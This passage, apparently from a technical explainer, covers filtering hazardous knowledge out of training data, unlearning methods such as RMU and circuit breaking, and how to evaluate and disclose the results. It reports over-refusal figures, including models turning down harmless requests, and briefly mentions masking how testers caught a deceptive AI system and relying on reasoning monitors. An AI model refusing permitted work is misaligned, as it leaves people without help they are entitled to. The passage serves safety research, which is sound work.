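The gate controls access only to the developer's own library. A member of the public can paste a document into the prompt, and a model with web search can find documents online. The station report and the magazine article are both public, so gating them would achieve little if the model could search news sites. Retrieval makes more sense for specialist documents that are hard to find or understand. The researchers add that filtering would still help when a model can look things up, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give monitoring systems more to examine. This benefit depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning.

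The developer could keep a second library, open to everyone, of leaflets from hospitals and poison centres. It would supply rare advice that the model had learned badly or not at all.

### Choosing a treatment

The choice depends mainly on which part of the document is dangerous. Masking suits a report in which a few words contain the method and the rest makes sense without them. Rewriting suits a page whose facts should stay but whose wording could teach the wrong lesson. Markers and gated retrieval suit knowledge that some users need and others might abuse, and both require a provider that controls access to the model.

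The magazine article is the least certain case. The researchers who developed token filtering expect it to work on text about how people test and monitor AI systems, but they tested it only on medicine. The developer would also have to add examples of good behaviour separately, because masking those passages does not supply them.

| Document | Treatment | What the model can still learn | Main risk |
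|---|---|---|---|
| Station report | Replace the substance's name and the method with placeholders | What happened, who was hurt and how the city responded | The classifier misses a mention, or another report gives the same details |
| Poison leaflet | Keep the product names and symptoms; rewrite only the passage on the home remedy | All of the safety advice | The rewriting model alters or drops a fact |
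| Textbook passage | Keep it unchanged; if the chapter goes on to describe how to alter a strain, put that part behind a marker or in a gated library | How the disease works, how laboratories identify it and how the vaccine works | Crude scoring marks harmless sentences, and the model refuses students' questions |
| Article on the deceptive AI system | Keep the account of the deception; mask how the testers caught it and give safety researchers the full text through a gated library | What deception by an AI looks like and why people object to it | A model with web search finds the original |

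## Unlearning when warnings share the vocabulary of the hazard

If a developer discovers hazardous knowledge in an existing model and cannot afford to retrain it on better data, the remaining option is unlearning. This is a short run of further training that changes how the model processes the forget set while changing how it processes the retain set as little as possible. News reports, safety notices and textbook passages are hard to assign to either set because they share so many words with the forget set.

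The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the hazardous-knowledge test that the biology filter study later used. Researchers still compare new methods with RMU, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* did in November 2026.

### How RMU works

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the activations at one chosen layer. Its loss has two parts:

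forget loss = average over tokens *t* in the forget text of ‖M_new(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

retain loss = average over tokens *t* in the retain text of ‖M_new(*t*) − M_old(*t*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

- M_old(*t*) stands for the original model's activations for token *t* at that layer, and M_new(*t*) for those of the model in training.
- *u* is a random direction of length one, which the developer picks at the start and never changes.
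- *c* is a number that sets how far along *u* the activations should go.
- α is a number that sets how much the retain text counts.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

The forget loss pushes every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the retain loss penalises any change on the other text. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) worked out in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that the later layers then receive something close to random noise. As a result, the model has little confidence in any next token and writes wrong or nonsensical answers instead of politely refusing.

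Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its score on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (random guessing would score 25%), while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Further training often restores unlearned knowledge, so results like these mainly matter for models whose weights stay with the developer.

### What went into the two sets

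For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers they had used to write the test questions. For computer security, they had a language model rate passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on a scale of 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and kept those that scored 9 or more. They instructed the model that textbooks and other resources about hacking did not qualify unless they contained enough detail to carry out an attack. This is close to labelling by operational detail, whereas they chose the biology set by subject.

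They also collected a retain set of general biology papers, using keywords to exclude any on the hazardous topics. A similar filter would probably also remove most notices about dangerous outbreaks. They did not use these papers, because RMU worked better when the retain text was about something else. Retain text close to the hazard tended to teach the model what the forget set was meant to remove. They instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which researchers were still using for the same purpose in late 2026.

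Public-health notices were therefore in neither set, except where a Wikipedia article covered similar material. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using Wikitext as the retain set does not specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep. Zephyr's score in college biology hardly changed, but its score in virology fell from about 52% to roughly the level of guessing. The virology questions came from an ordinary exam, not the hazardous-knowledge test.

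Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. The station report and the poison leaflet are both about chemistry, so the same doubt is a reason for caution about unlearning either.

They were more confident about history, arguing that a developer can remove knowledge of past biological weapons programmes without much effect on medicine or general biology. That may be true, but the model could then no longer help a student or journalist researching such a programme. A better retain set would not prevent this, because historical reporting is part of what the developer is trying to remove.

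### A passage and a notice about the same bacterium

Suppose the forget set contains a passage from a laboratory study of a dangerous bacterium, and a health ministry has published a notice about the same bacterium. Both texts name it and use terms such as "strain", "airborne", "incubation period" and "antibiotic", but the study describes an experiment, while the notice lists symptoms and says when to see a doctor.

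Suppose also that the model represents the bacterium's name identically in both texts. Let *h*₀ be the original activations for the name and *h* the new ones. If the notice is in the retain set, training looks for the *h* that minimises

‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖² + α‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*h* = (*c*·*u* + α*h*₀) / (1 + α)

With α at 1, the name ends up halfway between its original meaning and the random point. A larger α protects the notice better but leaves more of the hazardous passage intact. If the notice is in neither set, and nothing in the retain set mentions the bacterium, the second term disappears and *h* = *c*·*u*. The model then loses the name's meaning in the notice as well as in the study.

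Real models are not this limited, because a token's activations depend on the words before it. A model could learn to scramble the name in a description of an experiment and preserve it in a list of symptoms. But training pushes the model toward this distinction much more strongly if it includes both kinds of text.

Putting the notice in the forget set would be worse still. RMU pushes every token of a forget text towards the random point, including those in "see a doctor". *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives another reason to keep the forget set small. It reports that unlearning text the model had never memorised contributed little to the intended forgetting and caused most of the damage to retained knowledge. The experiments used gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model to predict the forget text badly, so the result may not fully apply to RMU. Still, a developer who fills the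 forget set with every news story that mentions a pathogen risks this damage.

Li and colleagues also tested unlearning with textbooks on ordinary school and university subjects as the forget set. They used law textbooks to make Zephyr forget international and professional law. Its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted it to retain, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its overall MMLU score fell by only about four points.

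### How much nearby knowledge disappears

Some virology is hazardous, so to measure the loss of harmless knowledge more precisely, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless biology questions as close as possible to the hazardous ones. The questions covered topics such as how diagnostic tests work and how a virus evolved. The table gives Zephyr-7B's scores after each of five unlearning methods, ordered by how much hazardous knowledge remained.

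| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Harmless questions close to the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 98% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 67% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 47% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 36% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 26% |

RMU preserved general knowledge best, but the model still lost about half of its correct answers on the harmless questions. If we count only scores above chance, RMU removed 84% of the hazardous knowledge, 70% of the related harmless knowledge and 3% of the general knowledge. A developer who looked only at MMLU, which tests general knowledge, would have seen almost no damage.

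The methods rank in exactly the same order on the hazardous and harmless scores, so those that removed more hazardous knowledge also removed more of the harmless knowledge around it. None stands out as better at separating the two. On a second model, Llama-3-8B, the methods ranked in a different order from the first model, but the order was again almost the same on both scores, with only NPO and OrthoGrad swapped.

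The exact figures warrant some caution. With 100 questions, a score of 47% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Other models checked the biology questions, but no human expert did. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of them correctly before unlearning, so they were probably easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended. Where the researchers tuned a method themselves, they chose the settings based on the hazardous score and MMLU. Settings chosen to protect nearby knowledge might have done better.

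Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used open questions instead of multiple choice. They took keywords from the forget texts and had a language model write harmless questions around them. An automated judge gave the lowest mark to 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers, although the original model could answer the questions. The researchers then trained another model to search for harmless questions on any subject that would make an unlearned model fail, and 98.7% of the answers to these questions got the lowest mark. This second result shows that unlearning can cause failures on subjects far from the hazard, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

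Ko and colleagues also discarded any question answerable from the forget texts. If a hazardous paper defines a common disease, they do not count the loss of that definition as damage. The choice of forget set therefore affects how they measure damage as well as what the model loses.

### Questions that contain both

Some questions do not clearly belong to either set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient is botulinum toxin, which an attacker could use as a weapon.

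To test such overlap on a large scale, Hu and colleagues placed a hazardous question before an unrelated harmless one. They scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question the unlearned model reproduced. For five unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, the scores were between 0.19 and 0.33 when the harmless question stood alone and between 0.03 and 0.10 when it followed a hazardous one. In one example, an unlearned model still roughly stated a theorem by the mathematician Euler, with some meaningless symbols mixed in. When the same request followed a question about norovirus, the model's answer contained none of the theorem.

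The study reports no comparable score for the original model on the joined questions, so part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once. A user would rarely ask about norovirus and number theory together, but a news article often covers an outbreak, its economic effects and the government's response, and a reader may ask about all three.

That experiment did not include RMU, but Hu and colleagues tested it in another. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer with a term common in the forget texts, so that an algebra question, for example, had the name of a viral protein as one of its options. The RMU model's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the other methods' scores barely changed. A single term was apparently enough to disturb the model's reasoning about an unrelated subject. This is a serious weakness for a model meant to read the news,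 where the names of diseases and weapons appear in stories about elections, travel and sport.

### Summarising a document in the prompt

A user may only need the model to read a document about a hazard, not to know about the hazard already. *Deep Ignorance* tested this case with its filtered models and with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU.

In circuit breaking, the developer adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers. On benign text, these must leave the activations as they were. On hazardous text, they must turn the activations until they are at right angles to the original ones:

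M_new(*t*) · M_old(*t*) = 0

The aim is to disrupt the model's processing so that later layers can no longer recover the original information. RMU moves the model's representations of all hazardous text to one point, whereas circuit breaking only requires that they no longer point in their original direction.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set. An expert would know the answers, and a layperson could find them easily with the abstract but not without it. Filtered models did well on the "open-book" version of the test, which included the abstract in the prompt, but filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did not.

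Filtering training data removes facts but leaves a model able to read about them, whereas circuit breaking damages that ability. The damage is protective when an attacker pastes in a research paper and asks for an explanation, but harmful when a nurse pastes in an outbreak notice and asks for a plain-language version. The model can't distinguish these requests if circuit breaking disrupts its processing of the text before it identifies what the user wants.

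Diamant and colleagues found something similar with RMU. When they put harmless questions and answers about nearby biology at the start of the prompt, the RMU version of Zephyr's accuracy on the harmless questions that followed fell from 47% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of the version treated with ELM, which trains a model to avoid the words that mark expertise in a subject, rose from 28% to 93%. The ELM version had apparently kept much of the harmless knowledge and only needed related text in the prompt to use it.

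The protection is probably not worth the loss for news and safety notices, but it may be for technical papers. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker limited extra help, because the attacker could search without it. The argument is stronger for a pasted news report, because the user can already read it and a garbled summary withholds almost nothing. A specialist paper is different, because the user may need the model's explanation to make use of it.

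The open-book test used only scientific abstracts, so it does not show how circuit breaking affects plainer writing. A developer can test this by asking the treated model to summarise real notices and news reports, including ones that mention the hazard only in passing.

### How close the retain text should be

Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge closely related to the hazard, so the obvious remedy is to include some of that knowledge in the retain set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) supports this. It measured how far each retain example lay from the forget set in the model's activations, and found that performance deteriorated most on the closest examples. Its method therefore trains on nearby examples more often.

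Li and colleagues found the opposite with RMU, where close text brought back what they were trying to remove. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that close text can also cause a different failure. Its method searches a pool of retain examples for those most similar to the forget set. When the pool grew from 200 examples to 3,800, the average similarity of the selected examples rose from 0.70 to 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, and the model's behaviour on retained material collapsed.

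Adding what the model has lost to the retain set does not fully solve the problem either. Ko and colleagues added the questions their models failed, repeated the unlearning and found new failures each time. Restoring the answers also made it harder to keep the harmful content out.

These results are easier to reconcile if similarity in wording is distinguished from similarity in content. A notice that shares the hazard's vocabulary but contains none of the facts to be removed helps the model distinguish the two contexts, while a review article that restates those facts teaches them again. None of the studies has tested this distinction directly on news or safety notices, but *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) builds its retain set in a similar way. When the target is the *Challenger* disaster, the retain set includes questions about the space shuttle in general, such as the year of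 *Challenger*'s first flight, and questions that use the same word for something else, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks that treat overlap as the main difficulty. One of them, DUSK, uses documents that share some of their content and tests whether a model forgets only what is specific to the documents it should forget. The survey also describes a method in which a language model writes textbooks to serve as the forget set, so that no expert has to choose the documents. It warns that developers must still check, for each model, whether the model knew the material and how much the material overlaps with what should stay. A textbook on infectious disease would overlap heavily with what should stay.

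### Building the two sets

A developer could build the sets in this order.

1. **List facts, not subjects.** Write the knowledge to be removed as a set of questions, with help from a specialist, and check that the model can answer them. Drop any it can't, since trying to remove knowledge the model lacks may do more harm than good.

2. **Cut the forget set from passages.** Include a passage only if it helps to answer one of those questions, whatever its author's purpose. If the developer had decided to unlearn the chemistry, the station report's outline of the method would go here, but the panic, the injuries and the trial would not.

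3. **Pair each passage with harmless text that shares its terms.** Outbreak notices, treatment advice, news reports and textbook passages are all suitable. A specialist should remove anything that answers a question on the list. The textbook passage on the dangerous bacterium belongs in this group, and so does the poison leaflet, including the names of the two products.

4. **Add text that uses the same words for other things, and plenty of general text.** This should include articles in which a disease or weapon is only a passing detail, given how easily a single term can disturb RMU.

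5. **Vary the style of both sets.** If every forget text is a research paper and every retain text is a leaflet, the model may learn to tell papers from leaflets. It could then garble a harmless paper and still answer a hazardous question in plain English. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* rewords its retain questions for training so that their style matches the forget set.

6. **Set some of the paired text aside before training.** Write test questions from it, including some that mention the hazard and ask about something harmless, and keep them out of both sets. Documents that the specialists cannot agree on can go here too, so that the developer at least sees what happens to them.

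7. **Start with a small trial run.** If the model fails on a harmless subject, add text about that subject to the retain set and try again, with new test questions each time, because the next run may open gaps somewhere else.

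## Checking the result and disclosing what was removed

A developer can check a filter by reading some of the documents it removed and some it kept, and by testing a model trained on the remaining data. Reading should come first because it takes far fewer resources than a training run and shows which kinds of text the filter gets wrong.

### Reading a sample from each genre

A filter could delete most official warnings and still have a low overall error rate, because the web contains far more news than warnings. The developer should therefore draw separate random samples of news, official warnings, teaching material, fiction and research from both the removed and the kept documents.

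A standard formula gives the number of documents to read:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the error rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The developer doesn't know *p* in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points:

n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 384.2

Readers therefore need 385 removed and 385 kept documents per genre, or 3,850 across the five genres. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about 320 hours, or two months of work.

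The error rate among removed documents doesn't show how much of a genre the filter removed. In this invented example, 80% of the removals in each genre are mistakes.

| | News | Official warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Removed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of the genre lost by mistake | 0.8% | 8% |

A sample of 385 is less useful for the kept documents, where hazardous text is rare. If readers found no hazardous text in 385 kept news reports, the true share could still be as high as about 0.8%, or about 77,000 of the 9.9 million kept reports in the example. The developer can improve the estimate by reading more of the documents that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the extra sampling. The developer can also test the filter on hazardous examples that people found by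 other means.

### An audit of a real classifier

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, audited Maini and colleagues' classifier, which scores web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the flagged pages. Of 975 pages that the classifier had scored 5, Claude gave only 2.7% a 5 and gave 61% a 0 or 1. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets, which tell people who handle a chemical how it can hurt them and what to do after an accident.

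The researchers treated every page scoring 3 or more as harmful, which came to 4.7% of the corpus. Pages scoring 3 made up 2.7% of the corpus, and Claude gave 85% of those it checked a lower score. Pages scoring 5 made up another 1.0%. Even without counting any mistakes among the pages scoring 4, the share that belonged below the threshold was roughly

(0.85 × 2.7 + 0.61 × 1.0) / 4.7 = 62%

Minder and colleagues could tolerate this because they mostly used the classifier to choose which pages to comment on. They inserted a short passage into each flagged page, in which an imagined assistant reflects on the values at stake, and trained the model on both the page and the passage. A mistaken flag therefore only adds a comment to a harmless page, whereas the same mistake in a filter that deletes pages would remove a safety data sheet from the training data.

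The audit has three gaps that a developer should avoid. It relied on one model's judgement. It did not break down the mistakes by genre, so nobody knows how many safety data sheets the classifier flagged. As the researchers acknowledge, it also covered only flagged pages, so it could not count the harmful pages the classifier missed.

### Training a matched pair of models

Even an accurate classifier may make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues found that filtering with their best-scoring classifier failed to reduce weapons knowledge. The developer therefore needs to train two models that differ only in whether the filter was applied. Minder and colleagues trained both models on the same documents in the same order, but for the filtered model they masked the loss on everything the classifier had flagged. They then gave both models identical post-training.

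Training a pair of small models takes much less computing. Pretraining took about 790 hours of processor time for each 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6,300 for each 3-billion-parameter model, which was also trained on five times as much text. But small models can fail to show an effect that appears in larger ones. On a test of risky choices, the benefit of adding the comments from the start of pretraining, rather than only at the end, was about 4 percentage points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger.

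The developer should compare the two models on at least four abilities.

| Ability | A current test | Intended effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | Lower score |
| Neighbouring harmless knowledge | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test: 200 questions on routine laboratory work | No change |
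| Recognising a hazard and giving correct safety advice | Iris Safety Evaluations: requests ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with an added check of the advice | No change, or better |
| Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | XSTest: harmless prompts matched with similar unsafe ones | No change |

The first three tests appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In both knowledge tests, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The molecular biology questions have between four and ten statements each, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 15 chance of being right. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of 13 open-weight models, although the top five were within one point of each other. It came eighth in molecular biology, with 48.5%. A model whose pathogen knowledge had been successfully filtered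 should rank lower on the pathogen test than in molecular biology, but Beam's developers had not yet built filters for individual harms.

These questions are hard even for specialists, so a small model would probably fail most of them with or without the treatment. Developers testing small models need easier questions, such as the school and college biology questions in MMLU. They should also add some closer to the hazard, like the ones Diamant and colleagues wrote for unlearned models.

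The Iris tests are a good start for the third ability but need an extra step. Their grader labels a reply a "pivot" when the model doesn't do what the user asked but helps with something else, such as by offering safety resources. On harmful requests, a pivot and a bare refusal both count as a pass, and Beam passed 88.9% of the time. The grader doesn't check whether the safety advice is right, so a model that had lost its first-aid knowledge could keep the same score. Specialists should list the points a good reply must contain, and the developer should count omissions as well as errors, as *IatroBench* does.

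### When the longest answer wins

A score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, can exaggerate what a model knows. Random guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. It also reports that three language models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when given the answer options without the questions.

That is why they used two stricter versions of the test in their filtering experiments. The first omits the 405 questions that all three models had guessed, leaving 868. The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones.

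| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, then blocklist and classifier | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full test, both filtered models did worse than the longest-answer rule, and the unfiltered model beat it by only seven points. Of the two filtered models, the one filtered with the blocklist throughout scored higher on the full test but lower on the remaining questions, where the difference is too small to mean much.

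The second version hides the options and scores each answer by how probable the model finds it:

score = (1/k) × Σ log p(next token | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

The sum runs over the *k* tokens of the answer, and the highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the sum, so without dividing by *k*, a long answer would almost always lose. The researchers removed 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, leaving 1,076.

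The filtered models still beat chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Some of that success may come from guessing, because the researchers dropped a question only if all three models had guessed the answer. A developer could check this by applying the longest-answer rule to those questions.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To rule this out, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap stayed about the same.

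### Refusing harmless questions

Needless refusal, or over-refusal, means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest and a larger benchmark, OR-Bench, consist largely of such prompts.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran both on 21 open-weight models, along with tests of harmful output. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

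| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. With so few models, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the table shows that a developer cannot infer one rate from the other. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to many toxic ones. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates themselves are out of date.

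General ability tests don't detect needless refusal because they include few questions about sensitive topics. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two safety treatments whose models resisted harmful requests about equally well. On 1,000 harmless prompts from the hardest part of OR-Bench, the original model refused 53%, one treated model refused 66%, and the other refused 99%. The original model is the right baseline because a developer who saw only the 66% would blame the treatment for a refusal rate that was mostly present before it.

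Tests on ordinary conversations can also miss a model's failure to help with harmless requests. Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and pivoted on another 1.1%. But it failed to help with 18.5% of harmless requests related to the Iris harm categories, with rates of 12.3% for clearly harmless requests and 29.2% for those in a grey area. Every multi-turn conversation in this second test included at least one harmful request, which may have made Beam less likely to help with the harmless ones around it.

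A refusal test also can't detect missing knowledge. The small model that blamed botulism on bullying and peer pressure would pass, because it answered the question. The developer should have someone check the answers to the harmless prompts for accuracy and compare the two models' answers.

### What developers disclose

In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* reported that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what and how much they removed, how they filtered it or how they judged the result.

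Reflection, the company that makes Beam, answered only part of this in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* names the broad kinds of content that the company's safety filters targeted and says that Reflection excluded practical material on cyberattacks, such as the source code of malicious software. It doesn't include the share of data removed, sample documents or error rates for these filters, although it does include figures on other subjects, such as how many equipment failures in one training run were fixed automatically (89 of 99). Readers therefore can't tell whether Reflection removed any security advice along with the malicious software. This is only one company's report, so it can't show what the whole industry does.

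Academic teams have been more open. Tice and colleagues described their blocklist's rules, reported the share of text it flagged at each stage of training, and said they had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. They also warned that such a crude filter was probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

### Shared filters and the censorship objection

Developers could share filters instead of each building their own. Filters are easy to copy, and no developer benefits from having child sexual abuse material or instructions for biological weapons in its training data. Specialists would need to check a shared filter only once, and small companies could use it without hiring specialists of their own.

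Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tools also serve censors. A filter removes whatever its operator chooses, and a model cannot repeat what was never in its training data unless someone supplies it later. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter their data and compile keywords for content that violates "core socialist values". They also point to studies in which Western models gave censored answers in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship had shaped the available text. A government can therefore influence a model without access to its filter.

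Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since models without safeguards could help criminals and have already been linked to suicides. They also concede that governments have other means of censorship, such as banning foreign models. The Chinese example suggests that censors need little help making keyword lists. Classifiers are a greater concern because they can remove text that expresses a viewpoint, not just text that contains a name, and someone with new labelled examples could retrain a weapons classifier to find criticism of a government.

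Sharing a filter adds a further risk, because every model trained on data it filtered would have the same gaps. If only one company's filter wrongly deletes reports of a massacre, people can still ask another company's model. The risk of shared gaps is a good reason to share only filters with narrow targets, such as weapons instructions, and to leave broad categories like extremism to individual developers. Before adopting a shared filter, a developer should test it on news from several countries, including reports that embarrassed their governments.

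### What to publish

Outsiders could judge a filter much better if developers published its rules, some samples and its error rates by genre. Some of this information could also help people who want the removed material.

| Information | What outsiders could find out | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rule in plain language | Whether the developer removes methods or whole subjects, including political ones | Very little |
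| Amounts removed and error rates by genre | How much news or safety advice the model lost | Which genres still contain hazardous text |
| Sample of wrongly removed documents | Whether the mistakes affect a particular subject, country or language | Very little, if a specialist has read them first |
| Full blocklist, classifier and threshold | Whether the filter follows the published rule | A way to collect the same documents from a public archive |
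| Correctly removed documents | Whether the developer's idea of danger is reasonable | The hazardous material, already sorted |

*Deep Ignorance* released its models and code but withheld the documents it had removed. Its analysis supports that decision, because someone trying to restore the missing knowledge needs good text for fine-tuning, which may be harder to obtain than computing power. The study's harmless stand-in for such text, a collection of papers and questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000. Publishing the removed documents would save an attacker much of the work of assembling a collection, even if most of them were harmless.

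Developers can safely publish the first three items in the table and show the other two to independent auditors. According to Ball and Hackemann, the EU's AI Act already requires companies to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and legislators could extend this requirement.

Disclosure to the authorities offers no protection when the government wants the information removed. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of information suppression that work without the developer's cooperation. Researchers could ask a model about well-documented events in many countries and languages, then look for subjects on which its answers are much less informed than they would expect from the available news coverage.
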